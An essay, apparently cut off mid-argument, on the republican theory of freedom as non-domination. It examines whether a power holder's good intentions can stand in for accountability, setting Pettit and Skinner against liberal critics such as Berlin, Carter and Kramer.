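# Domination and Good Intentions: Whether Virtue Can Replace Accountability

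## What republicans mean by domination

In political philosophy, domination means being subject to another's power to interfere in one's choices when that power is not suitably checked. The concept is central to republicanism, a tradition of thought about freedom that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to modern parties of the same name. Republicans hold that a person under such power is unfree even if its holder never uses it. The vocabulary comes from slavery. Philip Pettit, the Princeton philosopher who has done most to develop the theory, notes in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave depend on the will of a master, the *dominus*.

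Slavery also supplies the standard test case, which is whether a slave with a benevolent master is free. The law lets the master beat, confine or sell the slave whenever he likes, but he happens to be kind. He lets the slave choose his own work, keep his earnings, marry and travel, and in thirty years he never interferes. The slave's daily life is much like that of a free labourer.

### Freedom as non-interference

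The best-known modern account of liberty seems to imply that a slave whose master never interferes has about as much liberty as his neighbour. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the Oxford historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1969) defined "negative" liberty as the area within which a person can act without obstruction by other people. The wider this area, the freer the person. Only human obstruction counts, so being unable to jump ten feet into the air does not make someone unfree.

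Berlin saw the political version of this result and accepted it. A "liberal-minded despot", he wrote, might leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom, perhaps more than a democracy would. On his account, negative liberty is "principally concerned with the area of control, not with its source", so how far a government interferes with me is a separate question from who governs me. The wish for a say in who governs may be just as deep, but Berlin thought it was a wish for something else, which he discussed as "positive" liberty.

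None of this commits Berlin to approving of the despot, who may be unjust and careless of equality. His reason for keeping the word narrow was that losses should appear under their own names. A person who gives up some liberty for the sake of equality has made a sacrifice, possibly the right one, and only muddles matters by calling it a gain in liberty. So a follower of Berlin can condemn the benevolent master for the indignity or the inequality of the arrangement. What he apparently cannot say is that this particular slave lacks negative liberty. (Some later defenders of non-interference deny that their view has this consequence.)

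### The older answer

In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, Quentin Skinner (2002), a historian of political thought, traces the Roman legal distinction between freedom and slavery and its later influence. In his translation, the *Digest* of Roman law divides all people into the free and the slaves, and defines slavery as an institution that subjects someone, contrary to nature, to the dominion of someone else. A free citizen is *sui iuris*, able to act in his own right, while a slave is in the power of his master. These definitions don't mention how the master behaves.

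English common lawyers took over the Roman distinction in the Middle Ages, and members of Parliament used it against the Stuart kings. They complained of actual interference, including forced loans and imprisonment without stated cause, but Skinner shows that they also objected to the crown's claim to a prerogative, a discretionary power to imprison and to tax without Parliament's consent in times of necessity. If the king held such a power, they argued, his subjects enjoyed their property and liberty by his grace, and people who hold everything by another's grace are slaves. Henry Parker, a pamphleteer on the parliamentary side, made this argument in 1640 while attacking Ship Money, a levy that Charles I had extended to the whole country. If subjects can do nothing except presume well of their princes, he asked, "Wherein doe we differ in condition from the most abject of all bondslaves?"

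On Skinner's reading, Thomas Hobbes was trying to discredit this way of talking when he defined liberty in *Leviathan* (1651) as merely the absence of external impediments. Bentham and the later utilitarians followed Hobbes, and by Berlin's time the rival view was nearly forgotten.

British writers still drew on this idea in the 1770s, when they argued over the American colonies. In *Additional Observations*, Richard Price (1777) distinguished a state's liberty from the mere absence of oppression. He allowed that people may happen to enjoy liberty under the most despotic government, but if they owe it to the mildness of their rulers, it is only a precarious indulgence. He wrote that private individuals who have masters are not free, "however equitably and kindly they may be treated", and he thought this strictly true of communities as well. His purpose was to show that even a gentle Parliament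 in London could not make the colonists free.

The modern revival dates from the last decades of the twentieth century. Pettit credits Skinner's historical work, including articles from the 1980s on Machiavelli, as an influence from the beginning. He first called the idea "antipower" in 1996, and renamed it freedom as non-domination a year later. Like Berlin's negative liberty, it consists in the absence of something other people might impose, but it requires the absence of the power to interfere, not just of interference itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) credits this revival with prompting most of the recent English-language work on the subject.

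### Pettit's definition

Pettit's *Freedom as Antipower* (1996) defines domination in three clauses. One party dominates another to the extent that (1) it is able to interfere with the other, (2) it can do so at will and with impunity, and (3) the interference would affect particular choices that are open to the other. Each clause rules out cases that meet the other two.

Interference, in the first clause, is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's situation of choice. In the paper, Pettit counts force, threats, punishment and manipulation, such as rigging an agenda or shaping beliefs by deceit. Accidents, bribes and rewards do not count, but an omission can. A pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the patient, as does one who will sell it only at an extortionate price. Interference does not have to be wrong. Someone who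 deliberately occupies the only telephone box to stop another person from making a call interferes with them, even if he has every right to stand there.

The capacity to interfere must be ready for use. Suppose that the kind master dies and his slave passes to a nephew overseas, who has never heard of the slave or the bequest. The law gives the nephew every power his uncle had, with no penalty for using it, but he cannot act on any of it until the news reaches him. Pettit calls such a capacity virtual and says that it amounts only to virtual domination. The same requirement has been used to answer an objection about groups. Keith Dowding pointed out in 2011 that for any person there is always some set of others who could stop him if they joined forces. If that were enough for domination, nobody could ever escape it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor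 whose students could drive her from the room if they all chose to. According to Pettit and Christian List's reply, students who have formed no common intention are merely a collection of individuals and do not dominate her. Whether that reply is enough is disputed.

The second clause contains two conditions, that the interferer can act with impunity and at will. "With impunity" means that the victim has no defence, no authority punishes the act, and the interferer need not justify himself or give up any benefit. "At will" means that he can begin whenever he pleases, without waiting for some independent circumstance to make the act legitimate. An employer who can dismiss a worker on a whim, but must then face a tribunal and pay a year's wages, can act at will but not with impunity. A bailiff faces no penalty for seizing furniture, but he cannot do it at will because he has to wait for a court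 order. Where both conditions hold completely, Pettit says, only the holder's own judgement limits the power.

The third clause ties domination to particular choices. A harbourmaster who can turn away any vessel he dislikes, and who answers to nobody, dominates boat owners. He does not dominate an inland farmer who has no boat, because the farmer has no choice for him to interfere with. If the farmer buys a boat, the harbourmaster dominates him too, but only in that matter. Likewise, a husband may dominate his wife only at home, and an employer may dominate his workers only at work.

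The benevolent master satisfies all three clauses. He can interfere, he can do so with impunity, and the choices in question make up most of the slave's life. Kindness is not part of the definition. Pettit makes the same point with a milder case, in which an employer could fire an employee for speaking for or against the government but lets her speak at election time. The employee has latitude because she can say what she likes, but Pettit does not call this liberty because she speaks only with her employer's permission.

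### Degrees of domination, private and public

Few people hold power as complete as the slaveholder's. Pettit lists more common examples: the husband who can beat his wife and face no more than mild disapproval from the neighbours, the employer who hires and fires on a whim, the teacher who punishes on a pretext, and the jailer who hardly needs to hide what he does to inmates. Domination varies in intensity, according to how freely the holder can interfere and how little he risks by doing so, and in extent, according to how many of the other person's choices he can affect. The importance of those choices also matters, so it is worse to be at someone's mercy over where one lives than over where one parks.

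If domination comes in degrees, a theory of it needs a standard for how much protection is enough. Pettit starts with the basic liberties, the choices that people need to flourish in a given society, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts. People are adequately protected in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The protection need not be absolute, and in some cases social norms and the prospect of disgrace will visibly restrain the powerful without help from the law.

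Husbands and employers hold their power as private parties, while kings and jailers hold theirs as part of the state. Roman writers called private domination *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. Pettit calls domination among citizens horizontal and domination of citizens by their government vertical. Protecting a servant from his master takes laws, courts and police, and a state that has these can interfere much more than any master can. A republican who wants the state to end private domination therefore has to ask who checks the state. Price wrote in *Additional Observations* that even a community with its own free constitution lives in slavery if another state can alter or suspend that constitution at its discretion.

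### Arbitrary power and checked power

Republican writers usually compress the second clause of the definition into the word "arbitrary". *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) quotes Pettit's 1997 version, which has "on an arbitrary basis" where the earlier paper had impunity and will. The word misleads many readers because in ordinary English an arbitrary decision is a capricious or unreasonable one. A critic could then object that the benevolent master, who decides everything sensibly, has no arbitrary power.

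Republicans call power arbitrary because of how someone holds it, regardless of the quality of the decisions. The word comes from the Latin *arbitrium*, meaning will or judgement. Skinner calls a power arbitrary if its holder can interfere with impunity, solely on the basis of his own will and with no obligation to consider the interests of those affected. Pettit warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference, meaning an unchecked one, with a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to behave badly. A master who weighs every decision with care still has an arbitrary power of interference. A judge who hands down a foolish sentence within the law, subject to appeal, does not have arbitrary power merely because she used her power badly.

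It follows that interference need not dominate. Suppose that a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice. That evening he asks for the key and she refuses. She has interfered with his choice, but on terms that he set and can change, so he is not at her mercy. Republicans make a similar claim about law. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a coercive state does not dominate its citizens if they share equally in popular control over what it does. Mill, in the older non-interference tradition, thought every restraint was, as a restraint, an evil, even when it prevented something worse. Republicans see no such evil in just law, and Price thought that just government "does not infringe liberty, but establishes it".

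The analogy between the friend and the state is far from exact. The drinker designed his own restraint, but no single citizen designs the tax code or can repeal it, and a citizen in a permanent minority may wonder how much control she really has. Republican theories differ most on what counts as a suitable check.

### Two claims about good intentions

People can distrust kindly rulers for two different reasons. The first is the conceptual idea that good intentions do not remove domination, because domination consists in the unchecked power itself, which the ruler still has. In this sense, philosophers say that freedom must be robust, meaning that it must hold even if the power holder's wishes change. The second is the practical concern that good intentions do not last, because power corrupts its holders or passes to worse people.

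Skinner argues that the republican writers he studied believed that living knowingly at another's discretion already takes liberty away. He reports that Ian Carter, a defender of freedom as non-interference, read the republican view as a set of empirical hypotheses about which institutions best keep interference low over time. Skinner rejected this reading because the writers were not making what he called the obvious point that arbitrary power leaves liberty less secure.

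Republicans hold different versions of the conceptual claim. Skinner thinks awareness of dependence constrains people by making them censor themselves and flatter those they depend on. He concedes in a footnote that subjects who *knew* their ruler would never interfere would be under no constraint. For Pettit, a person can be unfree without being aware of it, so someone who learns only afterwards that another person had power over her basic liberties discovers that she was not fully free at the time. Skinner and Pettit, who revived the theory, therefore disagree about the case of a benevolent master whose slave is certain of his kindness.

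Price held both claims, though not entirely consistently. His sentence about kindly treated dependants states the conceptual claim most plainly. A few pages later in *Additional Observations* he makes the practical claim, warning that "nothing intoxicates the human mind so much as power" and that it would be preposterous to rely on the discretion of any men. But he also grants that if some men were wise and good beyond all doubt, "they could not possess too much power", and that people who loved liberty would hurry to live under such rulers. He adds that subjection to God is the same as complete freedom. It is hard to see why perfect kindness would make a dependant free if kindness never can.

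The two claims also require different rebuttals. A long record of unchecked rulers who stayed gentle to the end would be strong evidence against the practical claim, but an opponent of the conceptual claim would still need an argument about what freedom is.

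## The republican argument that good intentions are not enough

The conceptual claim, that domination survives the kindness of whoever holds the power, needs an argument too. Pettit has been refining one since the 1990s. Pettit (1997) gave the republican view its first full-length statement in *Republicanism*. In a 2011 paper he turned one of Berlin's own arguments against Berlin, and in *On the People's Terms* (2012) he stated the conclusion about goodwill in its strictest form. Put together, the argument runs like this:

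1. A person is free in a choice only if every option in it is open, whichever option she prefers.
2. She is free in it only if every option also stays open whatever the power holder prefers.
3. The holder's self-restraint keeps the options open only while the holder's will stays the same.
4. So self-restraint does not make her free. Only external checks can.

### Adapting one's wishes

"Every option" covers only the options that belong to the choice, so the standard does not require that a person be able to do everything. *Freedom as non-domination*, the opening chapter of *On the People's Terms* (Pettit, 2013), describes a choice as a set of options, such as X, Y and Z, that exclude one another and leave no further alternative. The person must be able to take each option and know that she can. Sending a letter is an option for her as long as there are no problems at the post office. If a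 landslide has blocked the only road out of the village, she does not have that option, and the question of whether anyone has made her unfree to take it does not arise.

On the republican view, a person is free in a choice only if the options she doesn't want are open too. Hobbes disagreed. He defined a free man as one whom nothing stops from doing what he has a will to do, so an obstacle to something he has no wish to do does not make him less free. Berlin raised an objection to this idea that Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, calls devastating. Suppose a prisoner who wants to leave works on himself until he appreciates the regular meals and the quiet, and no longer wants to go. By Hobbes's definition he was unfree before and has now become free, though he is still locked in the same cell. If that were right, people could free themselves by wanting less,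 and a jailer could free his prisoners by teaching them to do so.

The contented prisoner may well be better off than the miserable one. Berlin objects only to treating contentment as freedom. Pettit says the only people likely to side with Hobbes here are economists who, as Amartya Sen has complained, fail to separate freedom of choice from the satisfaction of preferences. This premise is the least disputed in the argument, and a follower of Berlin cannot consistently dispute it.

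### Winning the holder's favour

Berlin compared options to doors. In a free choice, all the doors are open, including those the person never pushes. Pettit's 2011 paper adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could easily "close a door—or jam it, or conceal it" (quoted in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*). The three verbs correspond to the ways of interfering in Pettit's theory: removing an option, making it worse by attaching a penalty, or misleading the chooser about it.

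Pettit then argues by analogy that if a prisoner can't free himself by changing what he wants, he can't free himself by changing what his jailer wants either. The prisoner may flatter the jailer, make himself useful or play on his sympathies until the jailer leaves the cell unlocked, but he still needs the jailer's permission to go out. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Pettit imagines the Roman master as gullible as well as kind, so that the slave can "run rings around" him. The slave does nearly everything he likes but, Pettit says, only because the master allows it.

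The analogy between adaptation and flattery is weaker than it looks. A prisoner who adapts changes only his wishes while the door stays locked, but if he charms the jailer, the door opens and he can walk through it. A follower of Berlin can therefore agree that adaptation does not liberate anyone and still maintain that flattery does, for as long as it succeeds. To rule this out, Pettit needs the further principle that someone who can do as he likes only while another person goes along with it is not in charge of his own choice. The argument depends mostly on that principle, and a reader who rejects it need not accept the conclusion.

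There is still much to be said for the republican argument. If pleasing the powerful could make people free, we should advise a dependant who wants freedom to get better at pleasing them. The philosopher M. Victoria Costa, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of feminist views, makes a similar point about marriage. If only actual or attempted interference counted as domination, women who avoid interference by seduction, ingratiation or keeping out of the way would not be dominated.

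Critics can explain such cases without a new idea of freedom. Jonah Goldwater argues that the examples republicans give of unfreedom without interference do involve interference. This is plausible for the wife who placates a violent husband, since she is responding to an implied threat, and both Berlin and Pettit count threats as interference. Even the kindly master's slave suffers actual interference from the law, which will send him back if he leaves. Isolating the republican claim requires imagining a power holder who threatens nobody, even by implication, and a subordinate whom no one else is holding in place. Intuitions about that case are less firm than intuitions about slavery.

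A slave whose charm could never fail raises another difficulty. The master's power would always follow the slave's wishes, so the slave would seem to control it, much as the drinker controls the friend who keeps the key to his cabinet. Pettit would presumably answer that the drinker set the terms on which his friend refuses him and can change them, while the slave has no recourse if the master stops listening. But this answer also shows that ingratiation fails to liberate because it is fallible and leaves the slave without recourse, and not simply because it works through another person's mind, as voters' influence on governments also does.

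### The robustness requirement in six cells

Under what philosophers call the robustness requirement, a person's options must stay open both when that person's wishes change and when the power holder's do.

A housemaid has Sunday afternoons off. Her only options are to visit her sister, go to the market or stay in her room and read. Her employer can cancel the afternoon whenever he likes and put her to work, which removes all three options. He leaves her alone when he is in a kind mood and keeps her at work when he is in a hostile one, so there are six combinations of option and mood. In a second version of the household, the law gives servants the afternoon off, and an inspector and a court enforce it whatever the employer wants.

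| Option | No check, kind mood | No check, hostile mood | Effective check, kind mood | Effective check, hostile mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit her sister | open | closed | open | open |
| Go to the market | open | closed | open | open |
| Stay in and read | open | closed | open | open |

Without the law, only the three cells in the employer's kind mood are open, while with it all six are. Definitions of freedom differ over how many cells must be open. Hobbes requires only the option the maid prefers to be open in her employer's mood today. Berlin requires all three options to be open in that mood, and Pettit requires all six cells to be open. The maid can change which row matters to her by talking herself into preferring a quiet afternoon with a book, and she can make the kind mood last longer by praising her employer's singing, but neither opens a closed cell.

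As long as the employer stays kind, her Sundays are the same with or without the law. The law makes a difference only in the column where he is hostile, a situation she may never face, so more kindness cannot make up that difference. A kinder employer is less likely to turn hostile, but if he did, the same three cells would be closed.

The example gives the hostile mood the same weight as the kind one, however unlikely hostility is, and critics who think in probabilities reject this. The count also doesn't measure how free the maid is. If the kind mood is split into a cheerful mood and an indifferent one, there are nine cells, and six of them are open without the law. The open share has risen from a half to two-thirds although nothing in the household has changed. The argument depends only on whether the employer's will can close any cell. Pettit declines to define a free person by adding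 up free choices, partly because domination varies along so many dimensions that the sum would be very hard to do.

The maid's employer, when hostile, takes everything from her, but real ill will is often more selective. The political theorist Ian Shapiro gives an example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he beats up only black children. If the capacity for violence is enough for domination, the bully dominates the white children just as much, which Shapiro finds implausible. A republican can reply that both groups suffer domination and that the black children also suffer violence and fear. The reply is reasonable, but it means that domination alone can't explain everything wrong in that playground. It also leaves open which moods belong in the table, since a bully who has never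 paid any attention to a white child may have no mood in which he would hit one.

A related worry is that a person who needs protection in every possible world can never have enough of it. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who thinks the real evil is inferiority to other people, accuses republicans of being preoccupied with mere possibilities. Pettit answers by distinguishing what someone already has the power to do from what might come about. In the actual world, the maid's employer can already cancel her afternoon. A worse man might buy the house, but he has no power over her now, so she need worry about him only in proportion to how likely he is to appear. The columns of the table therefore cover only changes in the will of someone who already holds power, not every misfortune that might produce a new master.

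Finally, the law in the table works perfectly, whereas most laws only penalize interference. An employer who is angry enough may cancel the afternoon and pay the fine. Enforcement also depends on people. Suppose that the inspector acts only when he feels like it. Two moods for him and two for the employer make twelve cells. Nine are open, and the three closed ones are those in which the employer is hostile and the inspector is idle. The maid's odds have improved, since the goodwill of either man is now enough to protect her afternoon. By republican standards she still lives by permission, because she depends on that goodwill.

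### Why self-restraint does not count

The premise about self-restraint is nearly true by definition, because self-restraint depends on the power holder's own will and lasts only as long as that will does. An employer may sincerely promise never to cancel a free afternoon, but if nobody can hold him to the promise, it binds him only while he chooses to keep it.

Frank Lovett, a political theorist who has worked with Pettit, argued in 2010 that good character does not reduce domination even slightly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he locates domination in the structure of a relationship, not in its outcomes. An employer's power to dismiss people at will is part of the structure. Whether he actually dismisses anyone and whether the worker manages to avoid starving are outcomes. An employer who regulates himself changes only the outcomes.

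Pettit's 2012 version is almost as strict. He holds that domination persists unless external checks remove the option of interfering, replace it with another, or put it "cognitively off the menu". In the maid's case, a law that took away the employer's control over servants' hours would remove the option. A fine would replace "cancel her afternoon" with "cancel her afternoon and lose a month's rent". A custom so settled that no employer thought of breaking it might keep the option off the menu. Pettit also allows one kind of internal obstacle, but only if it disables the holder in the way a deep-seated neurosis does.

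A neurosis can count as a limit on someone's power to interfere, even though a conscience does not. The natural test is to ask what would happen if the holder wanted to interfere. An employer with a morbid dread of giving orders would try and fail. An employer who thinks it wrong to cancel a servant's holiday would succeed easily, but he never tries because he never wants to. The robustness requirement tells us to vary his conscience, whereas a neurosis would persist even if the employer's wishes changed.

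Oddly, this means that a brute whose phobia stops him from acting doesn't dominate the maid in this choice, while a saint with the same legal powers does. Republicans can accept that because they are describing the maid's position, not judging her employer's character. But the boundary between the two men is less sharp than the test suggests, because some people find cruelty so repellent that they could hardly order it even if they decided they should. Pettit now writes that a power holder's ability to interfere may vary with how psychologically congenial he finds intrusion, and he lists this among the things that determine how far domination extends. Taken at face value, that makes domination depend partly on the holder's character. Decent people find intrusion uncongenial, and if this reduces their ability to intrude, it also reduces domination at least a little, which Lovett denied. Pettit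 may have in mind only aversions strong enough to work like disabilities, but then he needs to say where ordinary decency ends and disability begins.

Feminist philosophers who study care have also objected to the strict view. A nurse who would never hurt a patient is still able to infect a wound instead of cleaning it. If that ability is enough for domination, Marilyn Friedman argues, nearly everyone who looks after a dependent person dominates them. Pettit has accepted a version of this, saying that in a state of nature loving parents dominate their children as much as uncaring ones do. The best republican defence is to define ability as what someone can do without facing a sanction, rather than what is physically possible. A nurse who works under professional rules, inspections and a criminal law against assault then lacks the relevant ability. These constraints, rather than her kindness,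 prevent her from dominating her patients. That seems right for hospitals, but it is harder to accept for a mother alone with her child, where no one is watching and the law intervenes late, if at all.

Even if self-restraint never suffices, it doesn't quite follow that only external checks do, because someone who holds power can also give it up. A master who signs an irrevocable deed of manumission acts from goodwill, but once he has signed, the freedman no longer depends on that goodwill. Good intentions can thus bring about freedom in the republican sense, even though they cannot substitute for it. The same holds for an employer who campaigns for a law that will bind him. Republicans deny that either could achieve the same thing by keeping his power and using it gently.

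An external check works even when nobody thinks about it. Pettit compares laws to antibodies. Immunity consists in having antibodies and is not a further effect they cause, and they protect even people who have never heard of them. In the same way, he argues, a good law gives people an undominated status by being in force, whether or not they notice. If so, the maid can be free without knowing of the law that protects her.

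### What people do under unused power

Republicans argue that lacking this status can make the maid's life worse, because power changes how people behave even when it is not used. Hamilton cites Pettit's example of a spouse who heaps praise on a belligerent partner to head off his temper. The partner may never do anything, because the praise works. Similarly, a worker who has watched the boss dismiss colleagues will do as he is told and keep his opinions to himself, even though the boss has never threatened him. The slave of a kindly master is likely to fit his actions to the master's interests, because he can reasonably expect trouble if he does not.

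Living by permission also makes it hard to plan. The maid can enjoy each free Sunday as it comes, but she can't promise her sister that she will be there at Easter, and she would be unwise to pay in advance for Sunday lessons. She has to plan around a guess about someone else's future mood. These are real harms, but if we count only actual interference as a loss of freedom, we will tend to miss them or to classify them as something else.

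The remaining harm is the loss of equal standing. Pettit judges it by the eyeball test, a standard of adequate protection he introduced after 1997. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Pettit applies the test to both the breadth of a person's freedom, which is the range of choices that a society protects for everyone, and its depth, which is how secure each person is in making them. Passing does not require equal wealth. One citizen may travel by private plane and another on foot, provided the first has no power to stop the second from travelling.

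Pettit's test depends on whether people have good reason to be afraid, not on whether they feel afraid. A timid man who trembles before his neighbours passes if none of them could harm him with impunity, while a defiant slave who stares down his master fails because he has every reason to be afraid. Pettit also notes that people may defer to someone because they want that person's affection or patronage, which is irrelevant to the test. A suitor's hanging on a woman's every word does not by itself mean that she dominates him.

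Laws may make people secure without restoring their standing in the eyes of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Melvin Rogers's work on black American republicans, which finds that nineteenth-century writers such as David Walker and Maria W. Stewart demanded both freedom from the arbitrary power of white Americans and a change in the attitudes that assigned black people a lower worth. Rogers argues that external sanctions were necessary but could not by themselves repair that denial of worth. This leaves the republican case against relying on goodwill intact, but it suggests that people who have checked the powerful may still have reason to care what the powerful think of them.

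### Subordinates who do not know or do not mind

If the maid doesn't know that her employer can cancel her Sundays, she won't flatter him, watch her words or hesitate over the lessons. All these harms depend on what she believes. She would also suffer them because of a lodger with no power over her, if she wrongly thought he owned the house. These harms therefore don't support the claim that unused power she doesn't know about makes her unfree.

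Whether she has lost her standing is harder to say. By Pettit's test she has, because the employer's power gives her good reason for fear whether or not she has noticed it. But much of the pain of unequal standing comes from everyone knowing who must defer to whom, and knowing that the others know. That shared knowledge is missing if the power is a secret, or a legal oddity that even the neighbours have forgotten. Then all that remains is that her Sundays depend on his will. That may still be a loss of freedom, but a republican has to argue for it from the premise about the power holder's preferences and the principle behind it, without appealing to the harms.

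If she knows and doesn't mind, she will probably flatter her employer and censor herself less, since she sees nothing to fear, although she may still keep her Easter plans vague out of prudence. Republicans can reply that making her peace with a master does not free her from him, just as a prisoner does not become free by growing content behind a locked door. This reply is strong if hardship has worn down her wishes. It is weaker if she has thought the matter over and judges that dependence on this employer is nothing to regret, because then she is disputing the theory rather than adapting to her situation.

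Kolodny's rival account gives the subordinate's attitude a much larger role. On his view, as Pettit reports it, one person is subordinate to another only if the stronger party uses or embraces their greater power, or the weaker party submits to it. Either could then end the subordination by changing their attitude. Pettit tests this on Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Nora's problem is inferiority, it would be enough for Torvald to be full of goodwill and perhaps to regret the power the law gives him over her, even if the law stayed the same.

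Pettit raises a further objection to this view. If the weaker party can end her subordination by refusing to submit, then she can be blamed for not refusing, and Nora must answer for her own meekness. If the wrong lies in the power itself, she avoids that blame, and the complaint is against a law that people can change. This is a good reason not to make the wrong depend wholly on how the weaker party feels. It gives less support to the claim that a wife who neither knows nor cares about her husband's unused power has lost any freedom.

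## The objection that reliable goodwill leaves people free

The most careful defenders of freedom as non-interference agree with republicans that a slave is almost always less free than his neighbours, however kind his master. But they think this is because a person's freedom depends on how likely other people are to stop her. On this view, someone with power over her reduces her freedom only in proportion to the chance that he will use it, and hardly at all if he will almost certainly never use it.

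### Counting combinations of actions

Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, begins with a narrow definition, on which one person makes another unfree to do something only by making it impossible. A garden wall makes you unfree to enter the garden if it is too high to climb, but not if you could get over it with a huge effort. You are also free to enter if the owner opens a door in the wall and credibly threatens to kill anyone who walks through. Carter argues that threats, like offers, work by changing which option a person prefers. An offer of $10,000 for not parking in a certain space will keep more drivers out than a $10 fine, yet few people would say the offer makes anyone unfree to park there.

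This seems to understate how much the powerful restrict freedom. A robber who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep the money or to walk away, but not to do both. Carter therefore measures overall freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. Someone who can do only one of x, y and z has three courses of action, while someone who can also combine them has seven.

Each combination then gets a probability, between 0 and 1, that somebody else would make it impossible if she attempted it. Adding these up gives what Carter calls her expected preclusion:

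E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

A higher total means she is less free. Carter uses probabilities because any judgement about freedom concerns actions that have yet to happen. He says it would be grossly counterintuitive to call two people equally free if others are 99% certain to stop one and only 1% certain to stop the other. He counts combinations without ranking them by importance, partly because people can't predict what they will later want to do with their freedom. Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, defends much the same view.

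One of the main republican arguments is that flattery cannot liberate anyone. This may be a good objection to cruder theories, but the condition "if she attempted it" answers it here. Suppose that the housemaid with free Sunday afternoons keeps her employer happy by never contradicting him. He leaves her alone, but he would cancel her afternoon if she did contradict him. She therefore cannot both contradict him on Friday and visit her sister on Sunday, whether or not she ever tries. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, use this point to argue that a person who has to curry favour is less free on the liberal view as well.

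Carter also distinguishes being free to act from acting freely. Joseph Goebbels remarked that anyone was free to write what he liked as long as he wasn't afraid of the concentration camp. Carter replies that all Germans, frightened or not, were free to write until they were arrested, but the frightened ones were not acting freely when they kept silent. All of them had probably also lost the freedom to combine writing what they liked with walking down the road unharmed afterwards.

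On this account, the kindly treated slave is unfree because masters change their minds, sell their slaves and die. Carter and Shnayderman say that he could be virtually as free as anyone else only if his master were extremely unlikely ever to interfere, whatever the slave did, to sell him or give him away, or to die without having arranged his release. They call this scenario mind-bogglingly unrealistic, and it is hard to see why such a master would not free him. Goldwater notes that the slave's unfreedom is then a contingent matter of likelihood, which Pettit considers inadequate. The critics can accept that contingency because slavery does make people unfree in the cases anyone will actually meet, which is all their account requires.

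### A 1% chance and a 5% chance

The two theories disagree most clearly when someone with unchecked power is less likely to interfere than someone whose power is checked. Suppose a potter sells from a square owned by a landowner. He can order her off whenever he likes, and no court would hear her complaint, but he is fond of the market, and the chance that he will close her stall tomorrow is 1%. In the next town, a weaver trades under a market official. The official can close a stall only on published grounds, has to give reasons, and answers to a tribunal that the traders help to choose. He is also stricter than the landowner, and the chance that he will close her stall tomorrow is 5%.

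Each woman would like to sell her goods, put up a political poster and collect signatures. She could do one or more of these in seven combinations, and closing her stall would rule out all seven. The potter has a 1% chance of closure, so on average she loses 0.07 combinations (7 × 0.01) and has 6.93 open. The weaver has a 5% chance, so she loses 0.35 (7 × 0.05) and has 6.65 open. For Carter and Kramer, the potter is freer, other things being equal, and the landowner's unlimited authority has reduced her freedom in these matters by a hundredth.

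Pettit's theory reverses the order. The landowner dominates the potter in everything she does at the stall, because he can interfere at will and with impunity. If the tribunal works, the official does not dominate the weaver, because he interferes only on terms that she and the other traders share control over. If he closes her stall, she loses a day's trade, which republicans can regret without calling it domination. Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, quotes Pettit's description of someone in her position as "non-free but not unfree".

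Besides the two percentages, the liberal result depends on how many combinations of actions are threatened and how long the interference lasts. Suppose the rules let the official stop only traders who do all three things on the same day. He then threatens one combination out of seven, and the weaver's expected preclusion falls to 0.05. She is now freer than the potter on both theories, although the official is still five times as likely to step in. Carter counts actions at particular times and places, so a landowner who evicts the potter for good takes away every combination that includes trading there on a later day, whereas a tribunal can give the weaver her stall back within the week.

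Checks on power will therefore often increase freedom as liberals measure it. Kramer, whom Carter and Shnayderman quote, adds that anyone who wants to make oppression less likely will usually do best to stop people from accumulating the power to oppress. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers why the two theories might reach the same judgements. Domination and probable interference might be the same thing described in two ways, or different things that tend to occur together.

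The market example separates them by fixing the percentages. Many people will feel that the potter is still worse off than the weaver, which suggests that the two are distinct. But that feeling is poor evidence, because the fixed percentages are hard to believe. Anyone who has dealt with a landlord will tacitly assume that the real figure is higher than 1%.

### The gentle giant and the deterred criminal

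Kramer offers a case in which a low probability is easier to accept. A man is so much bigger and stronger than everyone else in his community that he could overpower any of them and rule the place, but he has no wish to. He is gentle and keeps to himself, and his neighbours live much as they would without him. Kramer concludes that the man takes away hardly any of their freedom. By Pettit's definition, however, he dominates them all, because nobody could stop him from interfering or punish him if he did.

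Kramer's verdict is easier to accept here than it would be for a slave, perhaps because the law also treats a slave as property, his neighbours look down on him, and he cannot leave. Some republicans could use this difference to argue that the giant dominates no one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dorothea Gädeke holds that one person's power over another is domination only against a background of beliefs and practices that authorize it, and nothing authorizes the giant's power. But this condition would also imply that a warlord who has just seized a valley with hired gunmen does not dominate its people, and his rule looks like one of the plainest cases of domination.

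Republicans who maintain that the giant dominates people despite his goodwill have to explain why deterrence removes domination when goodwill does not. Suppose that another neighbour would like to burgle the house next door and stays away only because he fears prison. Republicans hold that an effective law prevents him from dominating the household. Yet he is still as able to break the window as he ever was. The law has only made him unwilling to do it, and the giant is also unwilling to do harm.

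Critics have therefore asked why fear of punishment should stop a man from dominating others if a settled lack of interest in interfering does not. If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, the burglar who is deterred by punishment still dominates the household, and deterrence can't free anyone. If a reliable motive for holding back is enough to end domination, the giant doesn't dominate anyone either, and his motive may be more reliable than the burglar's.

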